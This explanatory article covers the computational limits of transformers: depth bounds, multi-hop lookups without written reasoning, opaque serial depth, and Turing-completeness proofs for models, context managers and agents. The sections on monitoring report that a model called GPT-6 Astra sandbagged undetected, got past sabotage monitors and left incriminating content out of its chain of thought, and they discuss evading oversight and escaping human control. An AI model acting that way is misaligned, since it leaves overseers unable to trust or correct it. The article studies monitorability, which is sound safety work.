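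Merrill and Sabharwal also note that the bound concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real transformer may solve hard problems on short inputs. Their analysis excludes models that read their own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

### Shuffling five cards

Composing permutations shows why some problems seem to need a depth that grows with the input. Take five cards in a row and a list of shuffles:

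| Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the first card to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the first and last cards | B C D E A |
| Reverse the row | A E D C B |

Applying the shuffles one after another takes four steps. Two people can do it in two rounds. In the first round, one person combines the first two shuffles, which together turn ABCDE into ACDEB. The other combines the last two, which together turn ABCDE into ADCBE. That second combination amounts to the rule "take the cards from places 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5, in that order". In the second round, they apply this rule to ACDEB and get AEDCB, as in the table. With enough people, $m$ shuffles take $\log_2 m$ rounds, so 1,024 shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

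For some kinds of shuffle, the number of rounds doesn't have to grow. If every shuffle moves some cards from the front to the back, the order of the shuffles doesn't matter. A threshold circuit can add up the numbers of cards moved and take the remainder after division by five in constant depth. This shortcut doesn't work when swaps and moves are combined, because their order matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cards and then moving the first to the end gives ACDEB, but doing the move first gives CBDEA.

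David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in *NC¹*, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to $\log n$. If a fixed number of layers were enough for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists doubt this, but again nobody has a proof. (For four objects or fewer, constant depth is enough.)

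The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of shuffles, however. If each round takes two layers, 40 layers are enough for a million shuffles, about as many as fit into a context window of a million tokens. The TC⁰ bound therefore doesn't prevent a large model from composing sequences of permutations as long as any it will meet in practice. Only experiments can show whether training leads a model to the pairwise method.

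### Looking up one answer to find another

Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2024 a bound that needs no unproven assumption. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of $n$ people and the birthplace of each of $n$ mothers, and then asks where Anna's mother was born. The model has to find the mother, $f(x)$, and then her birthplace, $g(f(x))$. Attention consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, and each head passes a weighted average of earlier positions on to the last one. With $H$ heads that each pass on $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, a single layer must get some of these questions wrong if

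$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

The left side is the amount of information that reaches the last position, which consists of $d$ numbers plus a total weight from each head. The weights can depend on Anna's name but not on her mother's, because no part of the layer has looked that up yet. The information would therefore have to describe the birthplaces of all $n$ mothers, which takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits. A layer with 32 heads that each pass on 128 numbers and a total weight, at 16 bits each, delivers 66,048 bits, but describing the birthplaces of 6,000 mothers takes about 75,300.

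A second layer removes the obstacle in this example, since the first layer can look up the mother and the second can look up her birthplace. Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu later extended the result, showing that for any fixed number of layers, composing a long enough chain of functions requires the network's width to grow as a power of the input length.

### What models answer without writing anything down

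These theorems don't establish how much a real model can compute without writing out its reasoning. Researchers test this by telling a model to answer immediately and checking that it has produced no reasoning tokens.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans reported in 2025 that models do badly at combining two newly learned facts when they can't write out the steps. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in separate documents. The models could state each fact but did no better than chance on questions that required both. They did better when one of the two facts was a real one from their original training.

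Newer models can do much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of tasks. In 31 of them, the answer is a single token. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points, but its results were very uneven:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
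|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The study also estimates Astra's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about 3 minutes, with a wide margin of error. The same method gave 2.5 hours for Astra, with no upper limit on the error, because Astra scored 98% or more on ten sets of tasks and the collection had too few long ones. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers' own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

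One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks longer than two hours, and would conclude only that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes. But the 16 sets of tasks that gave a usable horizon on their own had a median of only two or three minutes. That figure is biased downwards because it leaves out the sets on which Astra scored almost perfectly. Astra clearly improves on GPT-5.5, but a single number doesn't describe such uneven abilities well.

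Questions that require several facts in a row test depth more directly, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, made up 24 prompts, most of them questions of this kind, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

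| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five lookups when some of the facts are fairly rary, and Sol's at two or three. He calls the test unsystematic and the questions unrealistic. He writes that earlier models had horizons of two to three minutes, and that these horizons had been doubling about once a year. At that rate, getting from 3 minutes to 15 would take more than two years.

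He suspects that Astra's design explains part of the jump. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that part of Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. In an ordinary transformer, the computation may have already passed the layer that stores a fact by the time it needs that fact. A loop gives the network another chance to retrieve it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) supports this idea with a model trained to use varying numbers of loops. The longest chain of facts the model could follow grew with every loop and reached 25, the longest tested, at the tenth loop.

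The amount of parallel computation can also limit what a model does in one forward pass. In a further experiment, the researchers who estimated Astra's horizon added meaningless counting tokens ("1, 2, 3, …") to the question. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. Because these tokens are part of the prompt, they give the network more positions where it can compute in parallel, but no more successive steps. They made little difference on several other tasks, and on one the score fell.

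### From one pass to a whole run

Sikka and Sikka base their limit on the total number of operations instead of the depth. Reading $N$ tokens takes a transformer on the order of $N^2 d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They argue that a model can't correctly carry out any task that needs more operations than that. According to their theorem, if a prompt of $N$ tokens contains a task of size $n < N$ that takes $n^3$ steps or more, a model or an agent built on it "will unavoidably hallucinate". They prove this by citing the time hierarchy theorem. They also conclude that, in general, one agent can't check another's answers to such tasks.

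One of their examples contradicts the theorem. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the usual method takes $n^3$ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain all $2n^2$ entries, so its length $N$ is at least $2n^2$. $N^2$ is then at least $4n^4$, which is more than $n^3$, so by their measure a single pass has enough operations. Its depth is also sufficient in principle, because a threshold circuit can compute all the products at once and then add them up.

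Other tasks do need more than one pass, but a model that writes $k$ tokens performs $k$ passes. Another of their examples is listing every string of a given length made from two symbols. There are 1,024 strings of length ten, so a model that writes one token per symbol makes 10,240 passes, and the computation grows with the length of the list. Similarly, a processor does only a small, fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, but it can run an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps by using more cycles.

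Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. They argue that each pass still has the same complexity, which is true but doesn't limit the computation in the whole run. Their better objection is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. Whether it is too small depends on the budget and the task, and the time hierarchy theorem doesn't establish what a model can do with 10,000 tokens or ten million. In theory, the benefit of written steps also depends on how many the model may write and how much it can remember.

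Agents can use tools as well. Sikka and Sikka argue that an agent can't check whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest, because there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes to compare. But a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route exactly in about

$$20^2 \times 2^{20} \approx 4 \times 10^8$$

steps, by reusing the best route through each subset of the cities. A laptop can do this in seconds. An agent that can run code needs only to write the program, which takes a few dozen lines, and compare the result with the claimed route. For a thousand cities this method would be hopeless too, but then the difficulty lies in the problem and affects any computer.

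Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than a single model, and that others are combining models with more rigorous methods. This undermines most of their claim about agents, since an agent normally runs a model many times and gives it tools. Their concern still applies to a model that must answer immediately. For example, a safety filter that reads a long transcript and replies with a single token can't reliably make a check that requires more successive steps than one pass allows.

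### Long reasoning has to pass through text

In a transformer, information can move to higher layers, at the same position or later ones, but never back to lower layers. A result from layer 40 can go through the first 40 layers again only if it leaves the network as a token and comes back as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits. If a task needs more successive steps than one pass allows, some intermediate results therefore have to appear in the text, where a person or another model can look for signs of misbehaviour.

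In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called for this kind of monitoring in a joint paper. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that they didn't know how often models reason in writing out of necessity rather than tendency. The depth argument applies only when the writing is necessary. If a model could solve a task without writing but writes anyway, further training might change that habit.

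Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much step-by-step computation can stay hidden in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a token. Each simple operation on one or two numbers counts as one step, and adding $k$ numbers counts as $\log_2 k$ steps, rounded up, because separate pairs can be added at the same time.

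They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units, and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple function, which makes 2 steps. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4. The output multiplies and adds, which makes 3, so the total is 9. For the 27-billion-weight version of Google's open model Gemma 3, with $T$ tokens of text, they get

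$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

or 11,662 steps at its maximum length of 131,072 tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The version with one billion weights has a depth of 4,490, so making the model about 27 times as large increased the depth only 2.6 times. These figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

Some other designs would allow far longer hidden computations. In a *latent* chain of thought, the model feeds its internal numbers directly back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If people can't read those numbers, repeating this 10,000 times in a network as deep as the largest Gemma 3 could form a hidden path of up to 117 million steps.

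The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) suggest a fixed standard. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned to use them by imitating material that people understand, and if its developers haven't since added new kinds of output or made the model use the tokens as a code for something else. This lets developers calculate the depth before they train a model. In models with published weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. But tokens still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the written reasoning illegible. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report the depth alongside direct tests of monitoring.

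### Where the safety argument is weak

The argument works only if dangerous behaviour needs more successive steps than one pass allows, and thousands of steps may already be enough for some of it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts in circuit complexity and was told that a depth limit must be very low to rule out much. Subramani guesses that a model might need at most three lookups to deliberately do badly on a test in a simple way, but many more to do so undetected or to escape human control.

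A model can also do more with about the same depth. After the reports about Astra's design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Astra solves far more without written reasoning than even the much newer GPT-5.5. The post that quotes Irving also mentions an estimate, which its author doesn't fully trust, that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double a model's time horizon without written reasoning. If so, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six and raise GPT-5.5's from 3 minutes to 19. This would fit the estimate for Astra, but OpenAI hasn't published the exact depth of either model, and repeating layers may help less than adding new ones.

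The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that loops add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have a similar effect. A looped model is therefore no more concerning than an ordinary model of the same depth, but its depth may be easier to increase. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, worries that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could raise it later. The evidence on whether more loops would help is mixed. One research model with 3.5 billion weights used an average of 32 loops in training and up to 64 afterwards, while the largest published looped model, with 20 billion weights, uses two.

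Finally, the text may contain the intermediate results without revealing what the model is doing. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI took this as a good sign, because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily disguise it.

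Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors in sabotage tests. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as the depth argument predicts. OpenAI also reported that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol in its alignment tests.

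Even honest reasoning helps only if the monitor interprets it correctly. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine report, describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of simulated tasks where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other tests, reading the chain of thought exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

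## Reasoning in written steps: what the Turing-completeness proofs assume

Writing tokens before the answer frees a model from the depth limit of a single forward pass. With enough written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Several groups have proved versions of this since 2019, and people often shorten the result to "transformers are Turing-complete". But every proof lets some resource, such as the context window or numerical precision, grow with the size of the problem. Both are fixed in a deployed model, so what it can compute on long inputs depends largely on the software around it.

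### A tape made of tokens

A Turing machine can overwrite any cell of its tape, but a language model can't change a token it has already written. The usual proofs therefore have the model write a log of the machine's run. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote, the direction its head moved and the state it entered. The model doesn't store the current tape, so at each step it works out the symbol under the head from the log.

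*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the model finds the symbol under the Turing machine's head. The model adds up all the head movements so far to get the head's position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position and reads the symbol the head wrote at that step. If the head has never been there, the symbol is still the one in the input.

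Take a machine that counts upwards in binary. Its head starts at the last digit. It turns each 1 into a 0 and moves left until it meets a 0, which it turns into a 1. Then it goes back to the right-hand end and starts again. From 011, which is three, the log begins like this:

| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol read | Where the model finds it | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Input | Write 0, move left, keep carrying |
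| 2 | 2 | 1 | Input | Write 0, move left, keep carrying |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Input | Write 1, move right, go back |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Step 2 | Write 0, move right, go back |

After three steps the tape holds 100, which is four in binary. The head started in cell 3 and has moved left, left and right, so it begins the fourth step in cell 2. The input has a 1 in that cell, but the latest log entry for it, from step 2, records that the machine wrote a 0. The model gets the machine's state from the last token, and the machine's table of rules is small enough to fit into the network's weights. One forward pass is therefore enough for each step of the machine.

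Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló published the first proof of this kind in 2019. Their transformer needed numbers of unlimited precision, an unusual form of attention, and position labels that contained $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$ for the $i$th token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) object that standard transformers can't store a number like $i$ that grows without limit, because their layers keep rescaling the numbers to a standard size.

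Merrill and Sabharwal also used this rescaling to match steps that concern the same cell. Attention computes averages, so after $i$ tokens the model has the head's position divided by $i$. Cell 3 appears as 0.3 after 10 tokens and as 0.15 after 20. If the model also keeps $1/i$, it has the pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These have the same ratio, so rescaling them to the same length makes them identical. The number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof still relies on idealised attention, which gives equal weight to all the tokens it selects and none to the others, and on a slightly non-standard form of rescaling.

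### How power grows with the number of steps

In this construction, the model writes one token for each step of the machine, plus the output. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a limit in the other direction. If $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$, then

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

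$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the wavy line means that logarithmic factors don't count. The upper limit holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by going through all the earlier tokens each time it computes a new one. The simulation can also reuse its working memory after every token, so it needs memory only in proportion to $t(n) + \log n$. Together, these limits give a scale:

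| Tokens written | With $n = 1{,}000$ | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in uniform TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | At most those that need logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | About 1,000 | All regular languages, and at most those that need linear memory |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems in P |

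A *regular language* is a set of texts that a finite automaton can recognise, such as all binary strings with an even number of 1s. For an input of $n$ tokens, writing about $\log n$ tokens, or ten for an input of a thousand, hardly helps a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would make a difference. With about $n^2$ written tokens, a transformer can determine whether a driver can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets, by following each street and recording the places already visited. No transformer can do this for every map with only about $\log n$ tokens, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

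Experiments with small models show the same benefit. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including composing permutations (like the card shuffles described earlier) and repeatedly squaring a number. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for networks with few layers, as one would expect if the steps make up for missing depth.

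### A window as long as the memory

Merrill and Sabharwal's log has one entry per step, and the model must be able to look up any entry, so the context window has to be as long as the whole run. Many long computations need little memory, however. The binary counter above takes more than a trillion steps to go through all the values of a 40-digit binary number but uses only about 40 cells.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that the window only needs to be about as long as the tape. The window holds the tape itself, arranged as a queue, rather than a log. In each forward pass, the model reads the next symbol to process from the oldest token in the window and the machine's current state from the newest. It then writes a token with the new symbol and state, and the oldest token drops out. After one pass per tape cell, the model has gone round the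 tape once.

This takes many more tokens. The model can change a cell only when that cell reaches the front of the queue, so one step of the original machine may take a full round. If the machine runs for $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells, the model writes on the order of $t \times s$ tokens. In return, the network can be tiny, with one layer, one attention head and a fixed number of bits. Li and Wang prove that

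$$\mathrm{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathrm{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

for any memory size $s(n)$ of at least $n$. In words, a transformer of constant size with a window proportional to $s(n)$ can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $s(n)$.

The same weights can run any program, because the network can simulate a universal Turing machine that reads the program from the prompt. Only the position labels have to change when the window gets longer, because they must mark the token exactly at the window's far end. An explicit formula gives the new labels.

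### What a hundred million steps cost

Suppose somebody wants to find duplicates in a list of 10,000 items by comparing every item with every item. That takes $10{,}000^2 = 10^8$ comparisons. If a model writes one token per comparison and produces 100 tokens a second, it needs

$$\frac{10^8}{100} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 12 \text{ days}$$

The log would also be a hundred times longer than a context window of a million tokens. With Li and Wang's method, a window of about 10,000 tokens could be enough, but the model might have to write $10^8 \times 10^4 = 10^{12}$ tokens, which would take over 300 years. (Both figures treat a comparison as a single machine step. A real Turing machine would need more steps, because its head has to travel between the items.)

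Sorting the list first is much faster. It takes roughly 130,000 comparisons and puts any duplicates next to each other. At one token per comparison, writing out the sort takes about 22 minutes.

A model that can run code doesn't have to write out the comparisons. It can write the slow method as a program of perhaps 100 tokens in one second, and a processor that performs a billion simple steps a second runs it in about a tenth of a second. By the rule of thumb of two operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights would perform $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations to write out the same comparisons. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this kind of problem when they call a polynomial number of forward passes with a large transformer "likely intractable in practice".

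### One fixed system or a family of models

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most of these proofs are not about the systems people use. They describe a *fixed system* as a triple $(T, D, C)$. $T$ is a trained model with fixed weights, a window of $N$ tokens and fixed precision. $D$ is the decoding rule, which picks the next token from the model's probabilities, for example by always taking the most probable one. $C$ is the *context manager*, the software that stores the text so far and chooses what goes into the window at each step.

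By the standard definition, such systems are Turing-complete only if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, a single triple computes it for inputs of *every* length. The proofs generally describe a *scaling family*, in which longer inputs get a model with a longer window or higher precision:

| Proof | Window | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Input plus everything written so far | Unlimited |
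| Merrill and Sabharwal | Input plus everything written so far | Grows with the logarithm of that length |
| Li and Wang | As long as the memory simulated | Fixed |

Cui and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen papers of this kind. All of them let the window grow, and only two kept the precision constant. Cui and colleagues compare the results to a theorem about circuits that John Savage proved in 1972. If a program solves a problem in $t(n)$ steps, then for each input length there is a circuit with on the order of $t(n)^2$ gates that gives the same answers. The theorem usefully limits how large the circuits need to be, but it doesn't make any one circuit universal.

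The comparison is a little unfair to Li and Wang, because circuits for different input lengths can in general be completely different, while Li and Wang's transformer keeps the same weights and changes only the position labels. It is more like a laptop that runs the same program while somebody keeps adding memory, and Noosphere89 was willing to call such a laptop Turing-complete. Kolaitis and Sengupta also defend unlimited input length as a useful abstraction because it lets theorists compare transformers with automata, though they add that real context windows have a fixed limit.

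As with the laptop, calling the design Turing-complete doesn't help predict what a deployed model can do with the window it actually has.

### The same window with different context managers

Cui and colleagues define a context manager so broadly that $C$ could run Python programs, which would make the whole system Turing-complete even if the model wrote the same token every time. They therefore restrict their analysis to simple managers, which can add or remove a few tokens at the ends of a stored text, move the window by a fixed amount and keep a small, fixed amount of other information.

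One such manager has the model summarise the window's contents when the window is nearly full, replaces them with the summary and carries on with the rest of the input. (Many coding agents do something similar, called compaction.) Whatever the system retains from the text it has already read must fit into the window. Cui and colleagues prove that a Turing machine with a constant amount of memory can simulate such a system, so the system can recognise only regular languages. For example, it cannot determine, for texts of every length, whether the second half repeats the first or whether a binary addition is correct.

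A counting argument shows why. If the window holds a million tokens, there are more texts of slightly over a million tokens than possible windows, so at least two of these texts must leave the system with the same window. From then on, the system will behave identically in both cases. If the second half of the input now repeats one of the two texts, the correct answer is yes in one case and no in the other, but the system will give the same answer in both.

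Any machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize only regular languages, so the amount of memory is more informative than that restriction. At about 17 bits per token, a window of a million tokens holds roughly 2 megabytes, and a summary of 10,000 tokens holds about 20 kilobytes. A system that works from such a summary may therefore fail on inputs far shorter than the counting argument requires.

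Another manager keeps the whole text in a queue. The model reads the first $N$ tokens, and the manager adds the new token to the end and removes the first one. Suppose the queue contains A B C D E F and the window holds two tokens. The model reads A and B and writes X, so the queue becomes B C D E F X. The queue stays as long as the input, so the system's memory grows in proportion to the input's length even though the model reads only two tokens at a time.

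Cui and colleagues use a 2024 construction by Dale Schuurmans and colleagues to prove that these systems can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with linear memory. If the model may write up to two tokens for each one removed, the queue can grow without limit, and Schuurmans and colleagues showed that such systems are Turing-complete.

Cui and colleagues call this method "appending" and describe it as a sliding window, but it differs from the kind that keeps only the most recent tokens. That kind permanently discards tokens once they leave the window, so the system has constant memory, as it does with summaries.

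| Context manager | What the system keeps outside the window | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Nothing it has already read | At most constant memory |
| Queue, one new token per step | Text up to the length of the input | Linear memory |
| Queue, up to two new tokens per step | Text of any length | Turing-complete |
| Memory the model can read and write | Anything it has stored | Turing-complete |

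The last row goes back to a 2023 paper by Schuurmans, who connected a large language model to an external memory. He showed by experiment that the model could carry out every kind of single step a universal machine requires. Cui and colleagues point out that his experiment isn't a mathematical proof of how a transformer performs those steps.

They conclude that context management affects a system's computing power more than the transformer does. That is reasonable for inputs of unlimited length. But when a task fits entirely in the window, a context manager that only moves text isn't needed, so the result depends on the model.

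### An agent with a memory and tools

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision could not be Turing-complete, even if its context window were unlimited. Arithmetic is enough to show this. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. With a fixed number of digits, the model's position labels eventually repeat, and attention weights become so small that they round to zero. Beyond some length, the model therefore can't give a different answer to each sum.

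This doesn't contradict Li and Wang's proof, because their transformer, unlike Qiao and colleagues', gets new position labels for each window length. The limit can lie well beyond current windows. In one standard 16-bit format, positive numbers below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ round to zero, so attention weights spread evenly over the text would round to zero only after about 33 million tokens.

Qiao and colleagues also consider unlimited precision. They prove that changing one earlier token in a text of $n$ tokens changes the final output of a transformer with $L$ layers by at most

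$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. For any fixed number of layers, this shrinks towards zero as the text grows. A single digit can change the answer to a sum, so on very long inputs the model can't always prefer the right answer by a fixed margin.

For a deep network, however, the bound becomes useful only for extremely long texts. With 40 layers, the fraction is larger than 1 for every text between 3 and about $10^{90}$ tokens long, so the theorem implies very little about a real model unless $C$ is extremely small. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete without this margin requirement.

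Qiao and colleagues prove that a type of agent can reproduce any Turing machine, even if its transformers have fixed precision. The agent has a memory, a transformer that decides whether to continue, another that carries out the next operation, and a few simple tools that read and write the memory. It runs in a loop and performs one step of the Turing machine each time round. The same tools work for every Turing machine.

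The memory must be able to grow without limit, which no real disk can do. In Qiao and colleagues' definition, the deciding transformer also receives the whole memory in every round, so its context window must grow too. By Cui and colleagues' standard, this is still a scaling family. An agent with a fixed window would need a tool to select the relevant part of the memory before the model reads it.

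Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions that contained between 1 and 30 operators. The single model could reason in writing but had to give its answer in one response. In the agent, one call to the model chose the next operation and another calculated it. The tools only copied numbers and put the result back into the expression, without doing any arithmetic. At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 18 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 23 with Llama3.1-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. These are the errors of GLM4.5-air over all lengths:

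| Result with GLM4.5-air | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or wrongly formatted answers | 11 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |

On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because it makes more calls and any of them can go wrong. The experiment shows that breaking a task into small steps and storing the results outside the model can prevent many mistakes. It doesn't test the theorem, because an expression with 30 operators fits easily into any modern context window.

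### What weights can express and what training finds

The Turing-completeness proofs construct weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their construction doesn't show that a transformer can learn to use written steps effectively. A model might learn a method from examples of up to 30 steps and then fail at 60, even though a model of the same size with different weights would succeed.

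*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies when training on short examples guarantees success on longer ones. It uses *C-RASP*, a small programming language whose programs count how often symbols have appeared and compare the counts. Earlier researchers had shown that, under an idealised form of training, a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if a C-RASP program can solve the task.

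Kraus and colleagues prove that this guarantee covers only problems in TC⁰, the class that already limits a single forward pass. This holds even if the programs write out intermediate steps, as long as the vocabulary is finite and the position labels are of a standard kind. Written steps let a transformer express far more than TC⁰, but for the additional problems there is no guarantee that it will learn a method that works at every length. Composing permutations of five objects is probably one of those problems.

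The difficulty is in the same lookups that a Turing machine's log requires. The model has to find all the entries for one cell and then pick the most recent. Transformers often fail to learn either operation in a way that works for longer texts. Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by changing what the model writes.

Kraus and colleagues give each cell its own *signpost token*, a unique label that the model can match directly. They also have the model record each change in a cell's value instead of the value itself. Suppose the entries for a cell are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one change to 0, so the cell now holds a 1. The model can work this out by counting, without having to identify which entry came last. With these two devices, they prove that transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that generalises to longer runs, again under idealised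 training. The number of tokens grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

The proof needs an unlimited supply of signposts, so the vocabulary grows with the problem. Kraus and colleagues note that $N/2$ signposts are enough for a model with a fixed window of $N$ tokens, since a signpost follows every ordinary token. A window of a million tokens would still add 500,000 items to the vocabulary.

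Kraus and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers with 25 million weights, training them on inputs of length up to 30 and testing them on lengths up to 60. The models had to determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s, evaluate logical formulas, and compose permutations of five objects. With an ordinary written method, they did badly on longer inputs. When they recorded changes, they reliably solved the first task at twice the training length. With signposts alone, they composed permutations at up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved this further. These figures are favourable because they come from the best three training runs for each method.

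Signposts in the prompt also helped three existing open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on formulas and permutations of up to 30 steps. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any reasoning, and they did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0". The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones may not need this help at such short lengths.

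Transformers can express a solution to every problem in P if they can write a polynomial number of steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, is therefore too pessimistic about what they can express when it attributes failures at exact reasoning to the architecture as well as to training, and describes chain of thought as only a partial remedy. The results of Kraus and colleagues suggest, more narrowly, that the architecture makes some methods hard to learn reliably even though suitable weights exist. Their theorem covers only idealised training, and a model that can run code may not need to learn such a method if it can write a program for it.

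### Where the system ends

Suppose somebody asks whether a model with a million-token window can check that two files of two million tokens each are identical. The model can't fit even one of the files in its window. If its context manager replaces earlier text with summaries, the model will be wrong about some pairs of files. If it can run an ordinary comparison program, it will get the right answer almost immediately, and so could a much weaker model. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies the context manager and the tools.

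A statement about what a system can compute therefore has to cover everything that can store or process information between one forward pass and the next. That includes the context window, the precision, the context manager, the programs the model can start, and anywhere it can write something and read it later. A file or a draft email can serve as external memory even if the developer didn't intend it. The statement also has to specify a limit on tokens and running time, because something a system can do in principle may take it 300 years.

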